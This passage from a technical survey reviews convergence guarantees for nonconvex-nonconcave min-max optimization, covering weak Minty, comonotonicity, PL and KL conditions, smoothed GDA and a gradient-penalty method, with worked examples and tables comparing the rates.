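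Diakonikolas and colleagues and Böhm reduce the noise with large batches. In Böhm's analysis the batch size is of order 1/ε², and the total number of sampled gradients of order 1/ε⁴. Pethick, Fercoq and colleagues (2023), in *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size*, keep the batch fixed and correct the bias. With F̂(z, ξ) for the gradient that a random sample ξ gives, their trial point is

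ẑ_k = z_k − ηF̂(z_k, ξ_k) + (1 − α_k)[ẑ_{k−1} − z_{k−1} + ηF̂(z_{k−1}, ξ_k)].

The bracketed term carries over the previous trial point's error and also evaluates the new sample at the old iterate z_{k−1}. Since z_k and z_{k−1} are close, most of the new noise cancels, and the rest enters with weight α_k. The second step has length α_kη, so decreasing α_k reduces both the noise in the trial point and the movement of the iterates, while the trial step η stays fixed.

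For α_k of order 1/√k, the expected squared gradient norm at a randomly chosen iterate falls as 1/√k, so the method again needs order 1/ε⁴ samples. For α_k of order 1/k, the iterates converge to a stationary point with probability 1. The method needs one more gradient per iteration than EG+ and requires the sampled gradients to be Lipschitz on average. It also assumes that the noise has bounded variance. *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) finds this assumption in all papers on stochastic extragradient for weak Minty problems.

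| Source | Condition | Range of ρ | Order of cost | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | weak Minty | below 1/(8L) | 1/ε² | no |
| Pethick and colleagues | weak Minty | below 1/(2L) | 1/ε² | yes |
| Böhm | weak Minty | below 1/(2L) | 1/ε² | no |
| Fan and colleagues | weak Minty | below 0.63/L | 1/ε² | no |
| Alacaoglu and colleagues | weak Minty | below 1/L | 1/ε², times logarithms | yes |
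| Pethick and colleagues, noisy gradients | weak Minty | below 1/(2L) | 1/ε⁴ | in a variant |
| Cai and colleagues | comonotone | below 1/(2L) | 1/ε | yes |
| Alacaoglu and colleagues | comonotone | below 1/L | 1/ε, times logarithms | yes |

### Interaction between the players

Comonotonicity has an interpretation in terms of second derivatives, which Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Landscape of the Proximal Point Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, found by studying the proximal point method. Their main tool is the saddle envelope,

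f_η(x, y) = min over u of max over v of f(u, v) + ‖u − x‖²/(2η) − ‖v − y‖²/(2η).

For small enough η, the problem in u and v is strongly convex-strongly concave, and its solution is the proximal point of (x, y). The gradient of f_η at (x, y) equals the gradient of f at this proximal point. The envelope f_η therefore has the same stationary points as f, and a proximal step on f is a GDA step on f_η.

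The envelope can be convex-concave even when f is not. This happens if the two matrices

f_xx + f_xy(I/η − f_yy)⁻¹f_yx and −f_yy + f_yx(I/η + f_xx)⁻¹f_xy

are positive semidefinite everywhere. The problem is then interaction dominant, because the mixed terms outweigh any negative curvature in each player's own variables. The first matrix resembles the Schur complement, with a term I/η that limits how far the max-player responds. The second is its counterpart for the reverse order of play. As Alacaoglu and colleagues note, interaction dominance is equivalent to comonotonicity with ρ = η.

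If all eigenvalues of both matrices are at least some m > 0, the proximal point method converges at a geometric rate from every starting point, provided it moves only part of the way to the proximal point at each step. For the quadratic with c = 1 and b = 2, the step η = 1/3 gives m = 1, and the method converges if it moves less than 80% of the way but diverges if it moves all the way. If m is zero or negative, the method diverges on these quadratics whatever fraction it moves, so m > 0 is the exact condition for convergence on them. *On the Linear Convergence of Extra-Gradient Methods for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2022) extends the geometric rate to extragradient. If dominance holds only in y, a variant with a separate fraction for each player needs only order 1/ε² steps, as long as y stays bounded.

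Grimmer and colleagues illustrate weak, intermediate and strong interaction with

f(x, y) = q(x) + Axy − q(y), with q(t) = (t² − 1)(t² − 9).

**Weak interaction.** When A = 0, the players don't interact, and there are four strict local Nash points, at x = ±√5 and y = ±√5. When A is small, the proximal point method converges geometrically to a nearby stationary point, provided it starts from a local minimum in x for some fixed y′ and a local maximum in y for some fixed x′.

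**Intermediate interaction.** A stationary point satisfies q′(x) = −Ay and q′(y) = Ax. Combining these equations gives x⁴ + y⁴ = 5(x² + y²), so x² + y² ≤ 10, and A(x² + y²) = 4xy(y² − x²) ≤ (x² + y²)². For A > 10, the origin is therefore the only stationary point. With η = 1/40, the origin repels full proximal steps until A reaches about 34.6. For A between 10 and about 34.6, the method has no stationary point to converge to, and it cycles.

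**Strong interaction.** When A is above 34.6, the origin attracts full proximal steps. Partial steps can converge to it once A reaches about 20, where interaction dominance begins to hold at the origin. In the experiments of Grimmer and colleagues, a stationary point attracted every run when A was large enough.

Strong interaction helps the method converge, but it converges to the origin, which is a poor solution. There f_xx = −20 and f_yy = 20, so each player's choice is locally the worst response to the other's. The origin is therefore neither a local minimax nor a local maximin point. With weak interaction, the same method could find a local Nash point.

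Methods that take several max-player steps for each min-player step may reach better stationary points than simultaneous updates do. *Semi-Anchored Multi-Step Gradient Descent Ascent Method* (2021) cites preliminary evidence for this and proves that one such method converges under the weak Minty condition.

### How restrictive is a single reference point?

The weak Minty condition compares the field at every z with the same point z*, and this excludes most problems with several solutions. Suppose that f has a stationary point z₀ with a nonsingular Hessian, and let A be the Jacobian of F there. At z₀ + td, for small t, F is approximately tAd, and the condition becomes

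t⟨Ad, z₀ − z*⟩ ≥ terms smaller than t.

This must hold for both d and −d, so ⟨Ad, z₀ − z*⟩ = 0 for every d. Since A is invertible, z₀ = z*. A problem that satisfies the condition on the whole space therefore has at most one nondegenerate stationary point, whatever the value of ρ.

The condition thus fails for the example of Grimmer and colleagues when A is small. It even fails for minimizing x⁴/4 − x²/2, which gradient descent handles easily. Grimmer and colleagues similarly criticize Minty-type theories because they assume a globally attractive solution and so cannot describe local solutions or cycling.

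Comonotonicity is even stricter. If f depends only on x, the condition requires every eigenvalue of f_xx to be either nonnegative or at most −1/ρ. For ρ < 1/L the second option is impossible, so f must be convex. At these values of ρ, the condition therefore permits nonconvexity only when the players interact.

Some of the restriction is an artefact of how one measures distance. For −x² + 5xy − y² with τ = 1, the trajectories are ellipses. In coordinates that turn them into circles, F is a pure rotation and the Minty condition holds with ρ = 0. Extragradient takes the same steps in either set of coordinates, and it converges on this problem for every η below 0.218. The value ρ = 0.67/L in the original coordinates therefore greatly overstates the problem's difficulty. But finding such coordinates requires second derivatives at the solution.

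The Minty condition holds on a small ball around any strict local Nash point, because the symmetric part of the Jacobian of F is positive definite there. EG+ then has its usual rate from any start close enough that the trial points stay within the ball. This guarantee is local, like those from linear stability, but it includes an explicit number of steps.

The weak Minty condition holds globally for several families of objectives. With ρ = 0, it covers objectives that are concave in y and either quasiconvex or star-convex in x, where star-convex means convex only along lines through the solution. With ρ > 0, it covers some instances of von Neumann's ratio game, a simple reinforcement learning model whose payoff is a ratio of two bilinear functions of the players' mixed strategies. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an instance of this game that satisfies the weak Minty condition but neither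 the Minty condition nor comonotonicity. Their theorem does not cover this instance because the strategies are constrained, but the constrained method of Pethick and colleagues does.

By contrast, nobody has shown either condition to hold for GANs or adversarial training, as Alacaoglu and colleagues acknowledge. Interchangeable hidden units give a reason for doubt, because permuting them in a solution gives another solution with the same payoff. If the two solutions are distinct and nondegenerate, the argument above rules out the weak Minty condition on the whole space.

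## Convergence rates under conditions on the inner maximization

The weak Minty condition jointly restricts both players' gradients and rules out most problems with several solutions. Other conditions restrict only the inner problem of maximizing f(x, ·) for fixed x. Under these conditions, f can be as nonconvex in x as any objective in ordinary minimization, and several methods still reach the 1/ε² rate of gradient descent.

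### Two kinds of stationarity

Methods in this family search for stationary points of f in both variables, of the value function φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y), or of both functions. The min-player minimizes φ in the sequential game. Even when f is smooth, φ may not be differentiable where the maximizing y switches between distant peaks.

Jin and colleagues get around this by using the fact that φ is never far from convex. For each y, f(x, y) + (L/2)‖x‖² is convex in x. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ(x) + (L/2)‖x‖² is convex too. This makes the Moreau envelope

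φ_λ(x) = min over x′ of [ φ(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖²/(2λ) ], with λ < 1/L,

a smooth substitute for φ. If the envelope's gradient at x has norm at most ε, then x lies within λε of a point where φ has a subgradient of norm at most ε. (At a kink in one dimension, every slope between those on the two sides is a subgradient.) For φ(x) = |x| and λ = ½, the slope of φ at x = 0.001 is 1, but the slope of the envelope is only 0.002, because the minimum is so close.

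In general, neither stationarity of f nor stationarity of φ implies the other. In the forsaken-solution game, φ has its minimum at x = 0, but no choice of y makes (0, y) a stationary point of f. The only stationary point of f has x ≈ 0.078, where φ has a slope of about 0.9.

### Gradient descent with a maximization oracle

Suppose that an oracle returns, for any x, a point ŷ whose payoff is within ε₀ of the maximum φ(x). Jin and colleagues alternate calls to this oracle with steps x ← x − η∇x f(x, ŷ). They prove that if f has Lipschitz constant M and η = γ/√(T + 1), the average squared gradient norm of the envelope over the run satisfies

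E‖∇φ_{1/(2L)}(x)‖² ≤ 2(Δ + LM²γ²)/(γ√(T + 1)) + 4Lε₀,

where Δ is the initial value of the envelope minus the minimum of φ. With the best γ, the first term is 4M√(LΔ)/√(T + 1), so a gradient norm of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ oracle calls. For L = Δ = M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1.6 billion, compared with 20,000 steps for smooth minimization. The oracle's error must also be of order ε²/L, or about 0.00002 here.

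The rate is slower because max_y f(x, y) can have kinks. In the almost bilinear game, xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), the oracle returns a ŷ near 1 when x is positive and near −1 when x is negative. A fixed step therefore makes x jump back and forth across zero, so the steps must shrink for x to approach zero, its globally optimal value. The method avoids the cycle that GDA falls into, but the pair (x, ŷ) never becomes stationary for f, since ∇x f = ŷ stays near 1 or −1.

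The convergence result relies heavily on the oracle, and global maximization is intractable in general. Adversarial training may be a favourable case, since Mądry and colleagues found that gradient ascent from many starting points reached very similar losses. If those losses are close to the true maximum, ascent acts as an oracle with a small ε₀.

### The PL condition

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition makes gradient ascent itself a reliable oracle. It requires a μ > 0 such that

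‖∇y f(x, y)‖² ≥ 2μ[φ(x) − f(x, y)] for all x and y.

If ∇y f is zero, the shortfall on the right must also be zero, so every stationary y is a global maximum. Strong concavity in y implies the condition, but some non-concave functions also satisfy it. For example, −4y² − 10 sin² y curves upward near y = π/2, but its only stationary point is its maximum at y = 0.

The PL condition fails in the almost bilinear game, where y = 0 is stationary for x = 0 but its value is ε/4 below the maximum. It also fails if an inner problem has a local maximum even slightly below the global one. Inner local maxima with similar loss values, as in adversarial training, are therefore enough for the oracle theorem but not for the PL condition.

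Yang, Orvieto and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity*, use the fact that φ has no kinks under the PL condition. Its gradient is ∇x f(x, y*) for any best response y*, and it is Lipschitz with constant 2κL, where κ = L/μ is the condition number. The Moreau envelope is then unnecessary, and the two kinds of stationarity nearly coincide. The distance from y to the nearest best response is at most ‖∇y f‖/μ, so

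‖∇φ(x) − ∇x f(x, y)‖ ≤ κ‖∇y f(x, y)‖.

The gradient of φ can be about κ times larger than the gradient of f. For f(x, y) = xy − 0.005y², where κ is about 100, the gradient of f at (0.01, 0) has norm 0.01, but φ(x) = 50x² has slope 1 at x = 0.01. Yang and colleagues show that from a point with ‖∇x f‖ ≤ ε and ‖∇y f‖ ≤ ε/√κ, about κ log κ further gradient evaluations lead to a point where ‖∇φ‖ is of order ε. Conversely, if ‖∇φ(x)‖ ≤ ε, gradient ascent in y alone finds a point that is stationary for f to within order ε, using a number of gradient evaluations of order κ times a logarithm.

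### GDA and smoothed GDA

With the PL condition in y, alternating GDA needs on the order of κ²LΔ/ε² steps to reach either kind of stationarity, where Δ is now the initial gap of φ. The dependence on ε is the same as in minimization. The factor κ² arises because the min-player must move slowly enough for y to stay close to its best response.

Smoothed GDA reduces this factor to κ. It adds a term (r/2)‖x − x̄‖² to f, where x̄ is a slowly moving average of x. For large enough r, the min-player's problem with x̄ fixed is strongly convex, which keeps x stable while x̄ moves towards a solution. For κ = 100, LΔ = 1 and ε = 0.01, smoothing reduces the order from 10⁸ to 10⁶, ignoring constants. Yang and colleagues also prove orders for noisy gradients without large batches: κ⁴/ε⁴ for alternating GDA and κ²/ε⁴ for smoothed GDA. If f is strongly concave in y, a more complicated method with three nested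 loops needs only order √κ/ε² gradients, which is the best possible.

### From stationary points to local minimax points

These rates do not distinguish a solution from a saddle of φ. Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classes of Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games*, study where GDA ends up under the PL condition. For a timescale ratio of at least 7κ² and small enough steps, they show that

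φ(x) − Γf(x, y) = (1 − Γ)φ(x) + Γ[φ(x) − f(x, y)]

decreases at every step until GDA reaches a stationary point, where Γ is a constant of at most 1/7 and the ratio is at least κ²/Γ. This function combines the min-player's true objective with the max-player's shortfall. It rules out cycles, and it yields a point with both partial gradients below ε within order 1/ε² steps, up to logarithms.

Fiez and colleagues also show that, at any ratio, a stationary point with f_yy negative definite is linearly stable for GDA only if it is a strict local minimax point. They conclude that GDA converges to a strict local minimax point from almost every start, assuming that the Jacobian has no eigenvalue with real part zero at any stationary point that is not stable.

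Their claim that f_yy is nonsingular at every stationary point under the PL condition is too broad. Consider f = x²/2 − y₁²/2, where the max player also controls a variable y₂ that does not appear in f. This function satisfies the condition with μ = 1, but its solutions form a line along which f_yy is singular.

The convergence theorem still holds because its eigenvalue assumption excludes such cases. If v is a flat direction of f_yy at a stationary point, then f_xy v must be zero, since otherwise the max-player's responses along v would give φ a kink. The Jacobian therefore has a zero eigenvalue. This makes the assumption more restrictive than it looks, because it excludes overparameterized max-players whose best responses form continuous families. Such networks are a main motivation for the PL condition.

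The theorem also requires the iterates to stay bounded. The function log(1 + e^(−x)) − y²/2 satisfies the PL condition but has no stationary point, and x grows without bound. Fiez and colleagues give no rate for reaching a local minimax point. As in minimization, gradient steps can take exponentially long to leave the neighbourhood of a saddle.

### KL conditions and double smoothing

The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) condition allows the gradient to be smaller near the maximum:

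‖∇y f(x, y)‖ ≥ c[φ(x) − f(x, y)]^θ, with c > 0 and 0 < θ < 1.

The PL condition is the case θ = ½. The payoff −y⁴ has θ = ¾, since its gradient vanishes faster than that of −y². On a constrained domain, the distance from a feasible first-order optimum replaces the gradient norm. Every stationary y is still a global maximizer.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Universal Gradient Descent Ascent Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization*, smooth both players' problems. Their method takes alternating, projected gradient steps on

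f(x, y) + (r₁/2)‖x − x̄‖² − (r₂/2)‖y − ȳ‖²,

then moves x̄ a small fraction of the way to x and ȳ a small fraction of the way to y. With r₁ and r₂ both above L, this function is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. The proof follows a combination of the function and its optimal values over some of the variables. That combination falls at each step apart from one error term, which depends on how far ȳ is from its best position, and the KL condition bounds that term.

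On compact convex domains, the method reaches both kinds of stationarity in order 1/ε² steps if θ ≤ ½ and order 1/ε^(4θ) if θ > ½. For a payoff like −y⁴, θ is ¾ and the order is 1/ε³. Concavity in y doesn't imply the KL condition, so the case where f is merely concave in y needs separate treatment, and the order there is 1/ε⁴. For example, if f is xy on the square [−1, 1]², the gradient in y is x and the shortfall can be 2|x|, so no θ below 1 satisfies the condition as x tends to zero.

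Zheng and colleagues also prove that one symmetric choice of parameters gives order 1/ε⁴ when either player's problem satisfies the KL condition, the min-player's problem is convex, or the max-player's problem is concave. The user does not need to know which player has the property. The theorem requires r₁ = r₂ ≥ 20L. In one experiment, f_yy was −28 at the solution, so L was at least 28 and the theorem would require a value of at least 560, but the method converged with 0.125.

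In further experiments, the method escaped the cycles in four games that satisfy none of the known conditions, so no theorem covers these runs. The four include the forsaken-solution game and the example of Grimmer and colleagues with A = 11. As earlier sections showed, the points the method reached in those two games are not solutions of the sequential game.

### Two-sided conditions and networks with hidden structure

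If the min-player's problem also satisfies the PL condition, then at any stationary point (x, y), x globally minimizes the objective for fixed y and y globally maximizes it for fixed x. Stationary points, Nash equilibria and global minimax points therefore coincide, and alternating GDA converges at a geometric rate if an equilibrium exists.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis obtain this two-sided condition from hidden structure. Suppose a player's loss is H(N(θ)), where N(θ) is the output of a network with parameters θ and H is strongly convex with constant μ. By the chain rule, the gradient in θ is the transposed Jacobian of N times the gradient of H. Its squared norm is at least σ²‖∇H‖², where σ is the Jacobian's smallest singular value. Because H is strongly convex, this is at least 2μσ² times the gap between the loss and its minimum. The PL constant is therefore μσ², and the condition fails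 if σ reaches zero.

As described earlier, wide networks keep σ away from zero because the parameters do not travel far. Step t has length at most a constant times a^(t/2)√P₀, where a < 1 and P₀ combines the min-player's initial gap in φ with the max-player's initial shortfall. The total distance is therefore at most a constant times √P₀. The proof requires the network to be wide enough that this distance is smaller than the radius of the region where σ stays away from zero, so the guarantee in effect covers runs that begin fairly close to equilibrium. The required width grows as the cube of the number of training samples, whereas comparable results for minimization need only linear growth.

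Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove a related result for games in which both networks have fixed random weights and the players choose the inputs. The payoff is bilinear in the networks' outputs, with small quadratic penalties. With suitable weight variances and a hidden layer at least 256 times as wide as the larger of the input and output, alternating GDA finds an ε-approximate equilibrium with high probability in O((1/ε) log(1/ε)) steps. Without randomness, choosing the inputs can lead to the false equilibria that Flokas and colleagues constructed.

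### A KL condition only near the inner optimum

The conditions so far forbid any suboptimal stationary y. Lu and Wang (2025), in a paper on a local version of the KL condition, require the inequality only where the max-player's shortfall is positive and at most

γ · dist(0, ∂φ(x))^σ.

Here ∂φ(x) is the set of subgradients (if the min-player has a separate cost or constraint, φ includes it), and γ and σ are positive constants. The region shrinks as x approaches a stationary point of φ. Their example shows why this helps:

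f(x, y) = −(1 − y²)² + x(1 − y²)³ + ½(x − 1)² − x, with x in [1, 2] and y in [−1, 1].

The max-player's best response is y = 0, which gives φ(x) = ½(x − 1)² − 1. The points y = 1 and y = −1 are also stationary, but their values are x − 1 below the maximum. This shortfall is 1 at x = 2 and only 0.01 at x = 1.01, so no fixed limit on the shortfall excludes these points for every x. A limit of (x − 1)/2 does exclude them, and the KL inequality holds within that limit with θ = ½.

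In the general case, Lu and Wang prove that, away from stationary points, the gradient of φ at nearby points x and x′ differs by at most L‖x − x′‖ plus a constant times ‖x − x′‖^((1−θ)/θ). Their method alternates between approximately solving the inner problem and taking a gradient step in x. Each inner solve starts from the previous y, and the steps in x are short enough to keep this y in the good region. The goal is to find a point near some x at which φ has a subgradient of norm at most ε.

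The method takes order ε^(−m) outer steps, where m is the larger of 1/(1 − θ) and σ/θ. It takes order ε^(−p) gradient evaluations, where p = m(2θ² − 2θ + 1)/(1 − θ). Both orders omit logarithmic factors. For θ = ½ and σ = 1, as in the example, both are 1/ε². Raising θ to ¾ with σ = 1 increases them to 1/ε⁴ outer steps and 1/ε¹⁰ gradient evaluations.

As Dong and colleagues point out, the first inner solve has no earlier solution to start from, so y has to begin near a global maximum unless the problem has other helpful structure. In the example, if y starts at 1, the gradient in y is zero and ascent never moves it. The min-player then minimizes ½(x − 1)² − x, which decreases all the way to x = 2. The point (2, 1) is a local Nash point, so it passes every local test, but x = 2 maximizes φ on the interval instead of minimizing it.

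A companion paper extends the approach to a max-player with constraints c(y) ≤ 0, where c need not be convex. Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization*, add a copy z of y and replace each constraint by

c(z) + ∇c(z)·(y − z) + (L_c/2)‖y − z‖² ≤ 0,

where L_c is the Lipschitz constant of ∇c. The left-hand side is never below c(y), so every permitted y satisfies the original constraint, and setting z = y shows that no feasible y is lost. For fixed z the new constraint is convex in y, which lets the inner solver proceed through a sequence of convex problems. With a local KL condition on this enlarged problem, the orders are the same as before.

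### A penalty for the max-player's gradient

Dong and colleagues look for a stationary point of f in both variables, without requiring y to be near a maximum. The point may be a maximum, a minimum or a saddle in y, the max-player's variable. Their method turns the game into the minimization of a single function.

It starts from a proximal response, the max-player's best reply when moving away from y has a cost:

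w(x, y) = the v that maximizes f(x, v) − (p/2)‖v − y‖², with p > L.

The cost makes this problem strongly concave, so w is unique and easy to compute. It satisfies ∇y f(x, w) = p(w − y). The max-player's gain from this response is the gap

G(x, y) = f(x, w) − (p/2)‖w − y‖² − f(x, y).

The gap is never negative. It lies between ‖∇y f‖²/(2(p + L)) and ‖∇y f‖²/(2(p − L)), so it is zero exactly when ∇y f is zero. The method minimizes the penalty function

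P(x, y) = f(x, y) + ρG(x, y)

over both variables. (Here ρ is the weight of the penalty, not the weak Minty constant.) The gradient of P requires no second derivatives:

∇P(x, y) = ∇f(x, y) + ρ[∇f(x, w) − ∇f(x, y)].

For large ρ, this approximately minimizes f subject to ∇y f = 0. If the usual multiplier rule applies at such a constrained minimum, there is a vector m with

∇x f + f_xy m = 0 and ∇y f + f_yy m = 0.

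Since ∇y f is zero, f_yy m must be zero. If f_yy is nonsingular, then m = 0 and therefore ∇x f = 0, so the constrained minimum is a stationary point of the game.

### From the penalty back to the game

The theorem needs a quantitative version of this argument. Near points where ∇y f = 0, Dong and colleagues assume the inverse-Lipschitz condition

‖w − y‖ ≤ K‖D‖, where D = ∇y f(x, w) − ∇y f(x, y),

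for some constant K. In words, a move from y to w must change the max-player's gradient by a proportional amount. They also assume that, for all large ρ, the points with P ≤ C₀ lie in one compact set, where C₀ is at least φ(x₀) + 1 and x₀ is the starting x. If f_yy is nonsingular at every point of that set where ∇y f = 0, the inverse-Lipschitz condition holds.

Suppose now that P ≤ C₀ and ‖∇P‖ ≤ ε at some point. The transfer of stationarity from P to f has four steps:

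- Since f is bounded below on the compact set, ρG is bounded. For large ρ this makes G and ‖w − y‖ small enough for the inverse-Lipschitz condition to apply.
- The identity ∇y f(x, y) = p(w − y) − D gives ‖∇y f‖ ≤ (1 + pK)‖D‖.
- The y-part of ∇P is ∇y f + ρD, so ε ≥ (ρ − 1 − pK)‖D‖. This bounds D, and with it w − y and ∇y f, by multiples of ε.
- The x-part of ∇P differs from ∇x f by at most ρL‖w − y‖, so ∇x f is of order ε too.

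A fixed ρ is enough for every ε. P has a Lipschitz gradient, so gradient descent reaches ‖∇P‖ ≤ ε in O(1/ε²) steps. Each step computes w by gradient ascent from y, which takes O(log(1/ε)) gradient evaluations. The total is therefore O(1/ε²) gradient evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor.

The method can start from any x₀ at which φ is finite and any y. Gradient ascent in y first reduces ‖∇y f‖ until P ≤ C₀, in a number of steps that does not depend on ε. The resulting y may be far from optimal, unlike in the method of Lu and Wang. But the required ρ depends on K and the size of the compact set, which are rarely known in advance.

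The game f = −x² + 5xy − y² shows the method at work. Since f_yy = −2 everywhere, the condition holds with K = ½. With p = 8,

P(x, y) = 5.25x² + (ρ/20 − ¼)(5x − 2y)².

For ρ > 5, P is convex with its minimum at the origin, which is the solution, so gradient descent on P converges from every starting point. GDA with equal step sizes diverges on the same game.

### Where the condition fails

For f = xy, the response is w = y + x/p, and the max-player's gradient is x at both y and w. The difference D is therefore always zero, but w − y is nonzero whenever x ≠ 0, so no K satisfies the condition. For every ρ, the penalty function xy + ρx²/(2p) has a saddle at the origin and is unbounded below. Gradient descent on it moves away from the solution, which extragradient finds easily.

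The almost bilinear game fails in a less obvious way. There f_yy = ε(1 − 3y²), which vanishes at y = ±1/√3. The max-player is stationary at these values when x = ∓0.385ε. (Here ε is the parameter of the game.) Along the whole curve where ∇y f = 0,

f = ε(3y⁴/4 − y²/2),

and this is lowest, at −ε/12, exactly at the two points with y = ±1/√3. Since G is zero there, P is also −ε/12 for every ρ. The two points therefore lie in every region that the theorem could use, and the nonsingularity condition always fails. The inverse-Lipschitz condition fails as well, because near these points a small change s in y changes ∇y f only by order s².

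For large ρ, the stationary points of the penalty function P are a saddle at the origin and two minima close to the degenerate points. With small enough steps, gradient descent on P converges to one of these minima from almost every start. Neither minimum is a stationary point of f, because ∇x f = y is about 0.58 or −0.58 there. A user who monitors only P would see convergence, but evaluating ∇f at the final point would reveal the failure.

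### Which stationary points the penalty method finds

Even where the condition holds, the limit may be a poor solution, because the method lowers P in y as well as in x. For large ρ, a stationary point with nonsingular f_yy is a strict minimum of P exactly when the Schur complement is positive definite. The test for a strict local minimax point also requires f_yy to be negative definite, but a strict minimum of P need not satisfy this. If f_yy is positive definite instead, the point is a joint local minimum of f, even though y is supposed to maximize f.

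An example from Dong and colleagues illustrates this. A regression model predicts x, an adversary chooses the label u in [−5, 5], and the loss is ½(x − u)² + R(x), where R(x) = 10x² + 23(cos x − 1). To handle the constraint on u, they let the max-player choose y and set

f(x, y) = max over |u| ≤ 5 of [ ½(x − u)² + R(x) − (u − y)² ],

which has the same value function. They note that y = 0 is a strict local minimum for the max-player at the stationary point (0, 0), and that the inverse-Lipschitz condition still holds.

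Near the origin, f = R(x) + (x − y)², and with p = 4 the penalty function is R(x) + (1 + ρ)(x − y)². Its minima there are at about (0.90, 0.90) and (−0.90, −0.90), where the adversary's label equals the prediction and the squared error is zero. A real adversary would answer x = 0.90 with u = −5, giving a worst-case loss of about 16.8, compared with 12.5 at the best choice, x = 0. The method has found a stationary point of f, as guaranteed, but this point is worse for the min-player than the origin.

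Dong and colleagues tested the method on quadratic games in which f_yy has both positive and negative eigenvalues. With three variables in total, the method brought ‖∇x f‖ + ‖∇y f‖ below 10⁻⁶ after 1,120 outer steps and 14,586 gradient evaluations. With 30 variables, it took 654 outer steps and 9,910 gradient evaluations. Gradient descent in both variables and three versions of GDA diverged each time. However, the max-player's payoff in these games is unbounded for every x, so the sequential problem has no solution. The experiments show that the method finds stationary points where simpler methods diverge, but not whether those points are useful.

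### The guarantees compared

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. "Both" means stationarity of f and of the value function φ. The last column gives the allowed starting points.

| Source | Assumption | Target | Order of cost | Initialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | maximization oracle | φ, by Moreau envelope | 1/ε⁴ oracle calls | any x |
| Yang and colleagues, smoothed GDA | PL in y | both | κ/ε² | any |
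| Fiez and colleagues | PL in y | f | 1/ε² | any |
| Fiez and colleagues | PL in y, no zero real parts at unstable points, bounded iterates | strict local minimax point | no rate | almost any |
| Zheng and colleagues | KL in y with exponent θ, compact domain | both | 1/ε² if θ ≤ ½, otherwise 1/ε^(4θ) | any |
| Zheng and colleagues | concave in y, compact domain | both | 1/ε⁴ | any |
| Lu and Wang, local KL | KL near the inner optimum | near a stationary point of φ | 1/ε² if θ = ½ and σ ≤ 1 | y near a global maximum |
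| Lu and Wang, constrained | the same for the enlarged problem | near a stationary point of φ | the same | y near a global maximum |
| Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis | hidden strongly convex-concave game, very wide networks | Nash equilibrium | log(1/ε) | random Gaussian weights |
| Dong and colleagues | inverse-Lipschitz condition, compact region | f | 1/ε² | any x with finite φ, after ascent in y |
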